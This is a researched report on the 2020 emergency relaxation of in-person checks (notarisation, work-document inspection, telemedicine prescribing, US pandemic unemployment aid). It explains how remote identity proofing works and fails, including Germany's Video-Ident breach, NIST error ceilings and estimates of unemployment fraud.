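# Emergency Remote Verification, Weak Security and the Lessons for Rushed AI Deployment

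## What did governments relax in 2020, and what had those rules protected?

Before 2020, many legal and financial steps required two people to be in the same room. A notary watched a borrower sign a mortgage, an employer handled a new recruit's passport, and in the United States a doctor had to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing certain drugs over the internet. When COVID-19 spread in March 2020 and governments told people to stay at home, these rules made it hard for people to get things they badly needed, such as wages, medicine or a cheaper home loan. Within weeks, officials let people complete the same steps by video, by email or on their word alone.

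Officials often relaxed face-to-face rules before anyone had tested a substitute for the checks they were giving up. The episode is a useful case for studying a broader worry, that systems people adopt in a hurry have weak security and then keep it. The same worry applies to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that companies release under competitive pressure. Judging the 2020 record first requires knowing what the face-to-face rules protected.

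### Four face-to-face checks

Identity proofing is how an agency that pays benefits, or a bank that opens accounts, checks that applicants are who they say they are. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidelines for it. NIST's *Digital Identity Model* describes the usual steps, and its *Glossary* defines the terms. The checker collects enough details to distinguish one person from everyone else with the same name, confirms that the documents are authentic, and then confirms that they belong to the applicant, for instance by comparing the applicant's face with a passport photo. If these checks succeed, the agency or bank opens an account and links it to an authenticator, such as a password or a security key.

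Authentication comes later, when the customer returns. The agency then checks only that the visitor controls the authenticator attached to the account. Strong authentication cannot make up for weak proofing, because an impostor who enrols in somebody else's name has a working password and passes every later check.

A benefit office also has to check whether the person it has identified is entitled to benefits. This is separate from the identity check, and an agency can drop one while keeping the other. Disaster Unemployment Assistance, the older US programme for workers who lose their jobs in natural disasters, gave applicants 21 days to prove that they had a job or were about to start one, according to the Department of Labor's *Questions and Answers Pandemic Unemployment Assistance PUA Program*.

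Notaries and witnesses protect signatures. State notary laws in the US typically require the notary to be in the same room as the signer, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Borrower, Don't Lend Me A Hand* (2020). The notary confirms who is signing from personal acquaintance, an identity document or the oath of a credible witness. Under English law, a person making a will must sign in the presence of two witnesses, who then sign in that person's presence, according to Eleanor Evans (2025) of the law firm Hugh James. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recently declined to remove that requirement because of the "important protective function" of witnesses, as quoted in Nelsons' *The Law Commissioner's Update To The Wills Act 1837*. Part of that protection comes from physical presence, because someone in the room may notice a relative standing over the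 signer whom a camera might miss.

American employers have had to inspect new recruits' documents and record the result on Form I-9 since 1986, when Congress made it unlawful to knowingly hire people without permission to work. The documents must reasonably appear to be genuine and to relate to the person presenting them, a standard the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) restated in *Optional Alternatives to the Physical Document Examination Associated With Employment Eligibility Verification* (2023). Holding the documents helps an employer judge whether they are genuine, and seeing the person helps the employer judge whether the documents relate to them. Even so, the check was never very demanding, and an employer could appoint anyone to carry it out.

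The doctor's examination has the most painful history of the four. Ryan Haight, an 18-year-old Californian student, died in 2001 from an overdose of the painkiller Vicodin, prescribed through an online pharmacy by a doctor who had never met him. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) described the trade behind such deaths in *Implementation of the Ryan Haight Online Pharmacy Consumer Protection Act of 2008* (2009). Website operators recruited doctors, often recent graduates in debt or retired doctors wanting extra income, who signed prescriptions based on an online questionnaire, faxed "medical records" or a telephone interview with the site's own staff. In 2006, 34 pharmacies supplying these sites dispensed more than 98 million doses of the opioid hydrocodone, about 2.9 million each, compared with about 88,000 for the average US pharmacy.

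All of the evidence in those schemes came from the customer, and nobody independent examined the patient. Congress responded in 2008 by making it an offence in itself, with limited exceptions, to prescribe a controlled drug over the internet without at least one in-person examination. Until then, investigators could treat a missing examination only as a warning sign. Congress specified that a prescription still needed a legitimate medical purpose even after an examination. The new rule added a step that websites could not automate, and prosecutors could easily prove when it had been skipped.

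### Signing electronically

Electronic signatures were lawful long before the pandemic, and the term covers two different kinds of signature. A simple electronic signature can be a typed name, a scrawl on a touchscreen or a click on "I agree". It records that somebody agreed, but evidence of who agreed has to come from elsewhere, such as control of the email account that received the document.

A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer applies a private key, which nobody else should have, and anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that this private key produced the signature and that the document has not changed since. The keys alone do not identify the signer, so a certificate authority issues a certificate that binds the public key to a particular person. The signature is therefore about as trustworthy as the identity check behind the certificate.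 European Union law grades signatures along these lines, and only the top grade, the "qualified" signature, automatically has the legal effect of a handwritten one.

Federal and state e-signature laws in the US did not remove the need for a notary or a witness. They let a notary work on electronic documents, but the signer still had to be present unless a further state law allowed otherwise. They also excluded wills, because the drafters saw special security concerns in them, according to the Idaho State Bar's *Legislating Solutions for a Virtual World*.

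### What changed between March and September 2020

Officials relaxed these rules in three ways. In some cases they moved the check online, so somebody still had to look but could do so through a camera or at an emailed copy. In others they replaced the check with the applicant's own statement, which is called self-certification. In the rest they kept the rule and the check, but the regulator announced that it would not punish certain breaches, which is called enforcement discretion.

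| Date in 2020 | Who acted | What changed | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | DEA | Doctors could prescribe controlled drugs after a video consultation with a patient they had never met | Moved online |
| 17 March | Office for Civil Rights, US health department | No privacy penalties for good-faith remote consultations | Penalty suspended |
| 20 March | Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | Employers could inspect work documents by video, fax or email | Moved online, through a suspended penalty |
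| 22–31 March | Governors of Iowa, New Hampshire, Illinois, Louisiana, Colorado, Arkansas, Maryland and Georgia, among others | Notaries could witness signatures over live video | Moved online |
| 27 March | US Congress | Self-employed and other uncovered workers could claim unemployment aid on their own statement | Dropped |
| 28 September | UK government | Witnesses to wills in England and Wales could watch by video, with effect back to 31 January | Moved online |

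The quality of the remote checks allowed by governors' orders varied widely. New Hampshire's notaries had to know the signer personally, use two separate third-party identity services or take the oath of a credible witness, and they had to keep a recording. Colorado accepted a government identity document shown on screen, but notaries had to confirm that both sides were looking at the same record and store the video for ten years, compared with three in Illinois. Arkansas limited the work to notaries with a link to a lawyer, a title agent or a bank, but let them use Skype, Zoom or FaceTime. Some states did not require notaries to keep any recording when the signer used pen and paper on camera, as the American Land Title Association, the title insurers' trade body, complained in *New RULONA Amendment Gives More Flexibility*. Its members insure against defective deeds, so they have a direct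 interest in stricter rules, but a missing recording does make it harder to settle a family's dispute over a signature years later.

Some states allowed remote notarisation before the governors' emergency orders. Virginia and Montana had done so by 2017, according to the National Notary Association's *Model Notary Act of 2022* (2022). The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts (2021)* records that a model law for states to copy included a section on it from 2018. Mayer Brown counted 22 states with statutes in April 2020, though several of those statutes had not yet taken effect or still lacked the necessary regulations. With their emergency orders, governors sped up a change already under way, and in some places they skipped the slow work of writing safeguards.

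Governments relaxed checks furthest for unemployment aid. Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for people outside the ordinary insurance system, such as freelancers and drivers for ride-hailing firms, and allowed up to 39 weeks of payments. Applicants stated which COVID-related reason applied to them and acknowledged that a false statement was perjury. In its *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance PUA Implementation and Operating Instructions*, dated 5 April, the Department of Labor told states to take "reasonable and customary precautions" against fraud, such as randomly auditing claims. Three weeks later it confirmed that, unlike the disaster unemployment programme, this one needed no proof of employment.

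Documents still affected the amount paid. An applicant who could not show 2019 earnings within 21 days received the state minimum, which was half the state's average weekly benefit, and could also qualify for the $600 a week that Congress had added to unemployment payments. States had to backdate claims to the first week of COVID-related unemployment, and applicants did not need to give a good reason for filing late. Because the Department had waived evidence of work and freelancers rarely have an employer who will object to a false claim, the identity check was the main remaining safeguard against false claims. How well it worked and how much money went missing are disputed.

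The health-privacy measure is the clearest example of a suspended penalty. The Office for Civil Rights told doctors that it would not fine them for holding good-faith remote consultations, on any medical subject, over video tools that were closed to the public. This let doctors use suppliers that had not signed a privacy contract with them. The legal requirements did not change, as the office stressed in its *Notice of Expiration of Certain Notifications of Enforcement Discretion* (2023).

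The relaxation for employers combines two kinds. Inspection moved online, since employers still had to examine and keep copies of the documents within three business days. Legally, though, ICE had only promised to use its discretion. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2020) warned clients that no regulation had changed and that relying on the announcement carried some uncertainty. Unlike most of the other measures, ICE's *DHS Announces Flexibility in Requirements Related to Form I-9 Compliance* included a plan from the start for re-verification, the practice of going back to people approved under a weaker check. The relaxation was to last 60 days, and every recruit hired under it had to bring the original documents in for inspection once normal work resumed.

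DEA relied on an exception for public health emergencies that Congress had written into the 2008 Act. On 30 September 2020, while its waiver was in effect, the agency published the final version of its 2009 rules implementing that Act. The ordinary requirement and the emergency exception have coexisted since then. The current temporary authority runs until 15 August 2027 under DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026).

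### The claim to be tested

Two terms from economics and political science often come up in discussions of measures like these. Path dependence means that earlier choices affect which later choices are available and how difficult they are. Lock-in is its strong form, in which switching to a better option has become too difficult to happen without outside help.

One part of the claim that rushed adoption locked in weak security is that safeguards lagged adoption, which can be tested largely by comparing dates. Some dates fit the claim well. Unemployment applicants could claim on their own word from the spring of 2020, while Congress required documents only from people paid after 27 December, as later Department of Labor guidance explains. Other dates fit less well. NIST (2025) added controls against injection attacks, in which a fraudster feeds false images into the verification software in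 place of the camera's picture, only in July 2025. The previous major revision dated from 2017, so this gap existed before the pandemic.

Lock-in also means that the result was hard to reverse. A rule can lapse on schedule while decisions made under it stand, such as a payment already made, a registered deed or the hiring of someone who has now been at work for three years. A relaxation can also outlive the emergency without being locked in, because officials like the remote procedure or have since repaired the check behind it. Evidence of lock-in would be a check that officials kept, despite knowing it was weak and having a better one available, because moving people off it had become too expensive.

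## How does a remote identity check work, and how does it fail?

The test for lock-in depends partly on how strong remote checks are. All of them have a disadvantage compared with checking someone in person, because the applicant chooses the room, the device and the camera, and the checker sees only what arrives over the internet.

Impostors exploit remote identity checks in four main ways. They can use stolen data, such as a leaked list of names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. They can forge a document or alter a real one. They can use a presentation attack, in which they present a fake to a genuine camera, such as a printed photo, a screen playing a recording, or a mask. They can also use an injection attack, which bypasses the camera.

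| Method | What a pass shows | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based verification | The applicant knows facts from somebody's credit or public records | Stolen data |
| Database matching | A real person has these details | Stolen data |
| Document photo, selfie and liveness check | The document looks authentic, and a face that seems live resembles its portrait | A good forgery, a mask or replay, an injection attack |
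| Live video with an operator | The same, and a trained person noticed nothing wrong during the call | A good forgery, an injection attack, a deceived or bribed operator |

### Checking what the applicant knows

In knowledge-based verification, a company with access to credit files or public records generates questions that only the real person should be able to answer, such as which bank issued their car loan or which of four addresses they once lived at. Anyone who knows the answers or can look them up can pass, including an ex-husband or a thief with a copy of the credit file, while the real person may fail because they have forgotten them.

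Officials knew about this weakness well before the pandemic. In 2015 criminals used stolen personal data to get past the questions protecting taxpayers' records at the US Internal Revenue Service. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that several agencies stop using such questions to verify identity. NIST's standard, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), now forbids the practice. Identity providers may still ask the questions as part of a fraud programme, where a wrong answer can be a reason to look more closely.

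Database matching requires less from the applicant. Software compares the name, date of birth, address and government number on the application with the records of the body that issued them, such as a state motor vehicle department, or with a credit bureau's file. This catches typing errors and many invented people. It also catches claims made in dead people's names, and Temoshok and colleagues require every provider to check death records. But the match doesn't check who is typing the details, so somebody with a complete and accurate set of stolen details gets the same result as the person they belong to.

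If a provider reveals which detail was wrong when it refuses an application, a thief can correct the stolen record and try again. Fraud specialists call this data washing, and NIST requires providers to prevent it.

Providers can connect the details to a person by sending a one-time code to a phone number or postal address already on record. NIST rules make a code sent by phone valid for ten minutes and one posted within the contiguous United States valid for 21 days. Returning the code proves that the person controls the phone or the letterbox. However, criminals sometimes persuade phone companies to move a victim's number to a new device, so NIST also recommends checking whether the number has recently been moved.

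### Checking a document and a face

The next method tries to reproduce, without a clerk, what happens at a counter. ENISA's *Remote Identity Proofing* (2022), a study by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, covers the usual steps:

1. The applicant takes a selfie or a short video with a phone or webcam.
2. Software looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera. This is the liveness check.
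3. The applicant photographs or films an identity document.
4. Software, a human reviewer or both examine the document for signs of forgery, for instance by comparing the machine-readable lines with the printed text.
5. Software compares the selfie with the portrait on the document.

If everything passes, the provider attaches the details on the document to the applicant.

An impostor can attack either the document or the face, and the choice determines which of these steps still offer protection. If the impostor forges a driving licence with a victim's name and the impostor's own photograph, the face comparison and the liveness check will both succeed, because the impostor is a live person whose face matches the photograph. The fraud can then be caught only by spotting the forgery or by checking a record that contains the victim's real portrait. Adding a strong face check to a weak document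 check therefore does little against forgers. An impostor who has the victim's genuine licence must instead produce a convincing imitation of the victim's face.

Chips offer the best protection against forged documents. Many passports and identity cards contain one that a phone can read at close range. The issuing state digitally signs the data on the chip, so an altered photograph would fail the signature check. ENISA rates the chip as the highest level of assurance that an identity document can offer remotely, but a provider that requires one will turn away people who lack either a document with a chip or a phone that can read it.

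Liveness checks, also called presentation attack detection, work in several ways. The simplest ask the applicant to turn their head or make some other randomly chosen movement, which a printed photo cannot do and an old recording probably won't match. Others look for involuntary signs, such as small eye movements, changes in the pupils or slight variation in skin colour as blood pulses through the face. Some use several camera positions or a depth sensor to estimate whether the face has depth, which helps detect flat images on paper or screens.

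ENISA sorted attacks on face checks into photos, video replays, three-dimensional masks and deepfakes, meaning synthetic or altered video of a real person. It warned in 2022 that asking users to make random movements stopped only unsophisticated attackers, because software that animates a false face in real time was improving quickly. ENISA's study is based on a literature review, a survey and interviews, and many contributors sell identity checks, so it is a better guide to the kinds of attack than to how often they succeed.

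Injection attacks are particularly hard for liveness checks to catch because the software analyses whatever video it receives, and a good enough fake can show a blinking, moving, three-dimensional face. Providers therefore also need evidence of where the video came from, such as signs that the "camera" is a program or that the "phone" is software running on a computer. ENISA recommended requiring applicants to use a dedicated app, partly because an app can check the phone's other sensors to confirm that the device is physical.

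In a live video check, an operator talks to the applicant and inspects the document on screen. The operator can improvise, and can notice and question things that software is poor at detecting, such as someone off camera whispering the answers. Temoshok and colleagues require operators to train in recognising coercion and to keep the applicant in view at every step. A fraudster can fool, threaten or bribe an operator, just as they could a clerk at a counter, so NIST requires controls against collusion by staff. The notaries who accepted an identity card held up to a webcam in 2020 were doing a rougher version of this check, usually with less equipment and training.

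### What error rates do at scale

An error rate that sounds low can affect a lot of people. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000,000 people apply for a benefit and 5% of them, or 50,000, are impostors. The agency's check stops 90% of the impostors but wrongly rejects 5% of genuine applicants, or 47,500 people.

The check stops 45,000 impostors and admits 5,000. It also rejects 47,500 of the 950,000 genuine applicants, who make up slightly more than half of the 92,500 people it turns away. An agency that treated every rejection as a caught fraudster would claim to have prevented about twice as much fraud as it had, and would leave tens of thousands of people without money they were owed.

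Letting people try again helps the many genuine applicants who fail because of a blurred photo or bad light, but it also gives impostors another chance. If each attempt is independent of the last, allowing two attempts changes the totals as follows.

| | One attempt | Two independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Impostors admitted | 5,000 | 9,500 |
| Genuine applicants rejected | 47,500 | 2,375 |

That looks like a good trade, at least if a wrong payment is about as bad as a wrong refusal, but not if attempts are unlimited. An impostor with a 10% chance on each attempt has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.9^10), so about 32,600 of the 50,000 impostors would succeed.

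Real attempts are not independent. A forged licence with a bad hologram will probably fail every time, which helps the agency, while an impostor who learns something from each refusal may do better than 65%. A gang with thousands of stolen identities does not need to retry. With a 10% success rate, it can expect about 100 accounts from every 1,000 identities, so limiting attempts per applicant is only a partial defence. Agencies also need to notice when many applications come from one device, or when one face appears under several names.

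NIST's 2025 standard puts ceilings on the errors of the individual parts.

| Error | Highest rate NIST allows |
|---|---|
| Face comparison accepts the wrong person | 1 in 10,000 |
| Face comparison rejects the right person | 1 in 100 |
| System accepts a mask, photo or other imitation of the victim's face | Under 7 in 100 |
| Document software accepts a fraudulent document | 1 in 10 |
| Document software rejects a genuine document | 1 in 10 |

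The figure of 1 in 10,000 covers only a stranger who sits in front of the camera and hopes to be mistaken for the victim. For someone who brings a mask or a forged card, the ceilings are about 7% and 10%, close to the invented figure in the example above. At just under 7% per attempt, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed about half the time. Software at both ceilings for wrongful rejection would turn away about 11% of genuine people on their first attempt, if the two kinds of error are independent. These ceilings are the worst results NIST tolerates, and good products should do better.

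Errors also affect some groups more than others. NIST requires that face comparison perform no more than 25% worse for any group, by sex, age or skin tone, than for applicants overall. If the system wrongly rejects 0.6% of all applicants, it may wrongly reject at most 0.75% of older women, for example. Other people fail before any software checks them, because they are homeless, have just changed their name or have no suitable document. Temoshok and colleagues recommend giving them a trained "trusted referee" who can weigh other evidence. This service costs money and takes time to set up, so it is easy to leave out in a hurry.

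### Germany's Video-Ident

German banks and regulators have argued for more than a decade about live video checks, known in Germany as Video-Ident. The customer joins a video call, shows an identity card and follows instructions so that the card's holograms are visible and an operator, or software in some services, can compare the customer's face with the photo. A customer who passes can open a bank account, take out a phone contract or create a qualified electronic signature.

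BaFin, the German financial regulator, allowed video identification six years before the pandemic. The industry association Bitkom dates its first circular on the subject to 5 March 2014. In June 2016 BaFin tried to tighten the rules. Only credit institutions would have been able to use video identification, and every customer would have had to make a bank transfer as extra proof of identity, according to *Germany*, a client note from the law firm CMS. An article from the banking publisher Kreditwesen recalled a year later that the proposal also included a check of customers' social media and caused an uproar in the financial world. BaFin suspended the new circular on 11 July 2016, and the 2014 rules stayed in force, according to CMS's *BaFin updates information regarding the transition period for new video identification procedures*.

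The replacement, which took effect on 15 June 2017, dropped the bank transfer, the social media check and the limit on which firms could take part. BaFin gave up these demands, its most burdensome, under pressure from an industry that already relied on video identification. It also added technical conditions, which the federal information security office, the BSI, helped to draft, so it did not simply return to the 2014 rules. According to BaFin's *New regulations for video identification*, firms had to encrypt the call from end to end, accept only documents with a machine-readable zone and enough verifiable security features, and keep recordings of the whole process for five years.

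From 2021, people could also use Video-Ident to access their electronic patient record, which holds diagnoses, prescriptions and treatment documents. In 2020 the federal data protection commissioner had declared the method inadmissible for health data that needed very high protection. The BSI had also warned about it. The government replied that it knew of no concrete security incident.

In August 2022 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, announced that the security researcher Martin Tschirsich had defeated six Video-Ident services by combining images from several video sources (erdgeist, 2022, *Chaos Computer Club hacks Video-Ident*). He fooled both human operators and automated systems, using free software and cheap materials and no sophisticated deepfake. He then opened a volunteer's patient record. The club said he could in principle have done the same to any of the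 73 million people with public health insurance.

The club had long opposed the method and wanted it abolished, but its demonstration is hard to dispute because Tschirsich reached real medical documents and the services had not noticed the attacks. The announcement does not count failed attempts, so it gives no success rate. Within days gematik, the agency responsible for Germany's digital health network, banned Video-Ident from that network until further notice. Tschirsich said those in charge now had to decide what to do about everyone whose identity a video call had already confirmed. This re-verification problem is harder than switching off a service, because most of those people are genuine.

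Banks continued to use video identification. In early 2026 BaFin's 2017 circular still shaped the practice, according to Bird & Bird's *Germany*, another law firm's note. The finance ministry published a draft ordinance on video identification in April 2024, and the German parliament's Lobbyregister (2026) still listed it as a ministry draft in July 2026. Lobbyists had asked the ministry to keep the 2017 rules on which documents are accepted, arguing that the draft would exclude some EU identity documents and weaken German banking.

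BaFin supervises only the financial sector, and other authorities may decide differently. The Bavarian Interior Ministry's *Anlage 1* (2025), a notice for firms with duties under money-laundering law, rules out video identification until further notice, even where it meets BaFin's requirements. A bank in Munich can apparently use a method that other firms in the city cannot use.

Health officials may have moved faster because nobody can make a leaked diagnosis secret again, whereas a bank can often reimburse a customer after a fraud. Gematik could also act with one decision for one network, while a ban in banking would have affected many firms.

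Germany had a stronger alternative throughout, an identity card containing a chip with a secure online function, but according to erdgeist, hardly anyone was using that function after more than ten years. This meets part of the test for lock-in, since officials kept a method with known weaknesses while a better one existed. But the emergency of 2020 did not create the situation, and low demand for the better method seems to explain as much of it as the cost of switching.

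The EU is now forcing the switch through its new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies almost in full from 10 July 2027. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority sets the detailed rules. Its February 2026 consultation draft would require firms that check customers remotely to use electronic identification at the EU's "substantial" or "high" assurance level, or a qualified trust service (Springlex, *Article 7 Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis*, 2026). Firms would have to justify using any other remote method, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Bird & Bird, writing about an earlier version, expected video calls to survive only as a narrow fallback whose conditions firms would rarely meet.

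In *EBF feedback on AMLA Draft Regulatory Technical Standard on Customer Due Diligence* (2026), the European Banking Federation asked to keep existing remote methods for now and to avoid what it called unnecessary re-verification of customers. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, firms will have to update existing customer files in order of risk, but need not finish by July 2027. AMLA completed the final version of the standard on 30 September 2026, and the European Commission still has to adopt it, according to AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026). The final version still allows alternative digital methods, as Liang (2026) reported in *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR*. A customer whom a bank accepted by video in 2016 may therefore wait past 2027 for a new check, even though a better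 method is available and the law sets a deadline.

### Forged video and the 2025 US standard

Tschirsich beat the German services without artificial intelligence. Since then, cheap software for generating faces and documents has made convincing forgeries much easier to produce. In the 2025 revision of the NIST standard, Temoshok and colleagues state that every type of remote proofing is "in some way vulnerable" to injected and forged media. They add that liveness checks make these attacks harder but cannot address all of them.

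Providers that check someone remotely must now use technical controls, such as detecting virtual cameras and tampered phones, to gain confidence that a real sensor produced the images. They must analyse all submitted photos and video for signs of manipulation, and test their detection software on both known forgeries and genuine material. If an operator is on the call, the operator must know the typical signs of manipulated video, such as delays, poor synchronisation or uneven skin tone, and must give the applicant unpredictable instructions, such as moving an object in front of their face. Some stronger measures are only recommended, including cryptographic confirmation that the images came from a trusted device.

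The standard is a limited safeguard. It is written for federal agencies, and private organisations follow it voluntarily. Providers may also replace a required control with a different one, as long as they document the change and tell the agencies that rely on them. At the highest of its three assurance levels, NIST does not accept remote proofing from the applicant's own device. The applicant has to go to a site that the provider controls and deal directly with a trained agent, in the same room or through a kiosk.

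NIST sets maximum error rates for face comparison and for detecting masks and forged documents, but not for detecting deepfakes. Providers must publish the results of their face-recognition and document tests, but they have to disclose how often their software misses forged media only when an organisation that uses their service asks. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well current products resist deepfakes. A vendor can truthfully advertise that it meets NIST's limits for face comparison and liveness while customers who haven't asked know little about how well it detects injected video.

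## How much US unemployment fraud came from missing identity checks?

In the spring of 2020, many American states began paying a new unemployment benefit without checking any identity document, and criminals filed claims in other people's names on a huge scale. Identity checks would have stopped some of this fraud, but nobody has measured how much. The states also had other weaknesses that even a perfect identity check would not have fixed.

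### Why Congress took applicants at their word

In ordinary US unemployment insurance, a state can ask the claimant's former employer to confirm the claim. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) covered freelancers and others who had no such employer. States also had no record of these workers' earnings, because they were outside the unemployment tax system, according to *Why Unemployment Insurance Fraud Surged During the Pandemic*, a 2024 study by the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC), a group of inspectors general that oversees relief spending.

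New weekly claims also rose from 211,000 in the first week of March 2020 to 6.6 million in the last, compared with a previous record of 695,000 in 1982, according to The Century Foundation's *The Pandemic and Unemployment Insurance Fraud*. Lawmakers feared an economic collapse and wanted to send out money quickly, so the CARES Act, the relief law of 27 March 2020, required states to let PUA applicants certify their own eligibility.

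Most of the money went to the right people, as Gene Dodaro, then head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), told Congress in February 2023 (Dodaro (2023), in *Unemployment Insurance*). He added that GAO had reviewed 30 studies of expanded unemployment benefits during economic downturns and found that the benefits helped to stabilise the economy. States had PUA running within 38 days on average, which would have been hard if each had first needed a way to verify the income of, say, a self-employed hairdresser.

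When Congress began to require proof of past work on 27 December 2020, it also made claimants confirm every week that COVID-19 was still keeping them from working. States had to have procedures for verifying identity, "to the extent reasonable and practicable". The value of the new documents depended on states being able to check them, and PRAC found that states still had limited means to verify what gig workers submitted. GAO found that one state had accepted a tax form printed in several fonts, with Social Security numbers that did not match the applicant's.

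### How large was the fraud?

GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) gives the most commonly cited estimate, that fraud between April 2020 and May 2023 totalled $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid. This covers the ordinary programme as well as PUA and the other temporary ones.

To estimate fraud in PUA, GAO picked 260 payments for closer review from a Labor Department sample of 2,540. Investigators compared them with death records and a national directory of new hires, looked for warning signs such as shared email addresses, and read the states' case files. One email address in the sample was linked to more than 2,000 other payments. GAO counted a payment as fraudulent only if the beneficiary was dead or the payment showed more than one warning sign.

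GAO then extrapolated from the sample to the whole system using imputation, which estimates unmeasured values from measured ones, and a statistical model of claims and economic conditions. It used a 95% confidence interval to allow for the size and design of the sample. If GAO repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true figure, provided GAO had correctly identified which sampled payments were fraudulent. GAO tried to limit errors in that identification by using several data sources and rounds of manual review.

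The Labor Department said GAO's estimate was too high. According to The Washington Times (2023), Brent Parton, a senior official at the department, objected that GAO had extrapolated from a small sample and had estimated "fraud risk" rather than fraud. GAO replied that it had been cautious and had probably missed some fraud.

The complaint about sample size is the weaker part of the objection, since a small sample mainly widens the interval. The doubt about whether warning signs amount to fraud is harder to dismiss. The department's own inspector general had flagged $45.6 billion of suspicious payments, including $29 billion to people whose Social Security numbers appeared on claims in more than one state. For DOL OIG's *COVID-19* (2025), an audit by that office, contractors followed up on 181 of these claimants in ten states. The states confirmed that $404,288 of the $1.6 million these claimants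 had received, or 25%, was fraud. In a parallel audit of claims made with dead people's numbers, states confirmed 52% as fraud, The Dallas Express reported.

These percentages don't transfer to GAO's estimate, because GAO usually required at least two warning signs. They also depend on what the states could confirm, and the auditors did not check whether the states' decisions were correct. The objection is a reason to lean towards the lower end of GAO's range, but it can't bring the total close to what the states reported.

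| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| At least $191 billion | All improper payments, including honest mistakes, as estimated by the inspector general |
| $100–135 billion | Fraud, as estimated by GAO |
| Over $60 billion | GAO's earlier minimum for fraud, from December 2022 |
| $45.6 billion | Payments the inspector general flagged as suspicious |
| $5.3 billion | Fraud that states said they had identified by March 2023 |
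| $1.2 billion | Fraudulent payments that states said they had recovered |

States had therefore identified about 4% to 5% of the fraud GAO estimated and recovered about 1%. Part of the gap comes from how states counted fraud. DOL OIG's *COVID-19* (2026), the last audit in the same series, found that ten other states reported no PUA fraud in 92 of 300 monthly returns. Hawaii reported none for 30 months in a row. The returns recorded identity theft separately, so a state that reported no fraud could still have had identity theft, but Minnesota did not report an impostor's claim as fraud unless investigators had identified the impostor.

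Some private estimates were far higher than GAO's. Blake Hall, the chief executive of ID.me, suggested in 2021 that the losses might reach $400 billion. His company was selling identity checks to state unemployment agencies at the time.

### When the checks arrived

In spring 2023 GAO asked state agencies which controls they had used in PUA and when. Forty-seven states and the District of Columbia answered. GAO's July 2024 report, *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*, gives the share of respondents that reported using each control.

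| Control | April 2020 | May 2020 | June 2020 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking government-issued ID | 35.4% | 54.2% | 58.3% | 85.4% |
| Outside identity-verification vendor | 18.8% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 79.2% |
| Matching against Social Security records | 52.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Checking internet addresses for suspicious patterns | 47.9% | 60.4% | 68.8% | 87.5% |
| Analysing claims data for unusual features | 43.8% | 54.2% | 58.3% | 91.7% |

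The April column makes the states look worse than they were. A typical state started its PUA programme on 4 May, 38 days after the CARES Act, so it had nothing to check in April. GAO appears to have included states without a programme in the total. The share checking ID drops from 85% to 60% in July 2021, just as states were leaving the programme, which would make little sense if GAO had counted only those still running it.

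June 2020 is a fairer starting point, since most states were paying claims by the end of May. In June, 20 of the 48 states still did not check government ID, and 34 had no outside vendor. By then applicants had filed about 8 million initial PUA claims.

Officials were also recalling events from up to three years earlier, and GAO did not verify their answers. A state counted as using a control in a given month if it applied the control at any point that month, even to only some of its claims, which probably makes coverage look better than it was.

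States added most of their ID checks before Congress required them to. The share of states checking government ID had reached 77% by December 2020, when the new law passed, and then rose only about eight more points. Officials in one state told GAO that they brought in a new identity service after suspicious claims surged in July 2020. Others said they added checks for bank accounts or addresses that appeared on several claims. These controls came fairly quickly for government computing, but after many of the false claims.

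### Old claims kept paying

Some states applied their new identity checks only to new applicants. Anyone they had already approved stayed approved.

GAO describes one claimant who applied in July 2020, a month before the state began using an outside identity service. The state never checked the claim with the service and paid more than $13,000 on it over 65 weeks. The warning signs included an unusual number of PUA claims from the same single-family house and a Social Security number that had no connection with the state and belonged to someone with a steady income elsewhere. Even if the state backdated the claim to the start of the programme, the payments must have lasted into the spring of 2021, months after Congress had tightened the rules.

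This mattered more in PUA than it would have in a short programme because Congress kept extending PUA, eventually to 79 weeks per person. An impostor who got in early could keep collecting for more than a year, whatever checks the state applied to later applicants. The 79.2% figure for outside vendors is therefore weak evidence of what share of the money had passed through an identity check.

GAO does not say how many states made this mistake, so nobody can calculate the total fraud it caused. Re-verifying existing claimants would have taken up scarce staff time, mostly on people who were genuine. But states could have started with claims that shared an address or a bank account.

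### How much can be blamed on identity checks?

Criminal cases give the best direct evidence that stolen identities mattered. PRAC reviewed 45 prosecuted schemes from 2020 and found that 35 of them, or 78%, used a stolen identity. In 29 cases, two or more people worked together. The largest was a ring near Atlanta that took more than $30 million after a healthcare worker sold patients' personal details to the others.

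GAO's range can't reliably be multiplied by that 78% to get $78–105 billion, because PRAC counted cases rather than dollars and prosecutors do not choose cases at random. An identity check would also have missed some impostors. The Atlanta ring had real people's details, which would pass a simple database match.

PRAC (2025) estimated what a simple match against Social Security records could have caught. It asked the Social Security Administration to check a random sample of 662,000 records from three relief programmes, including unemployment aid. For nearly 24,000 of them (3.6%), the Social Security number did not exist or did not match the applicant's name or date of birth. PRAC extrapolated this to about $79 billion of potentially fraudulent payments. More than $55 billion of that was in the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to businesses, according to the Washington Examiner.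 That leaves less than $24 billion for unemployment aid and a second business loan programme together.

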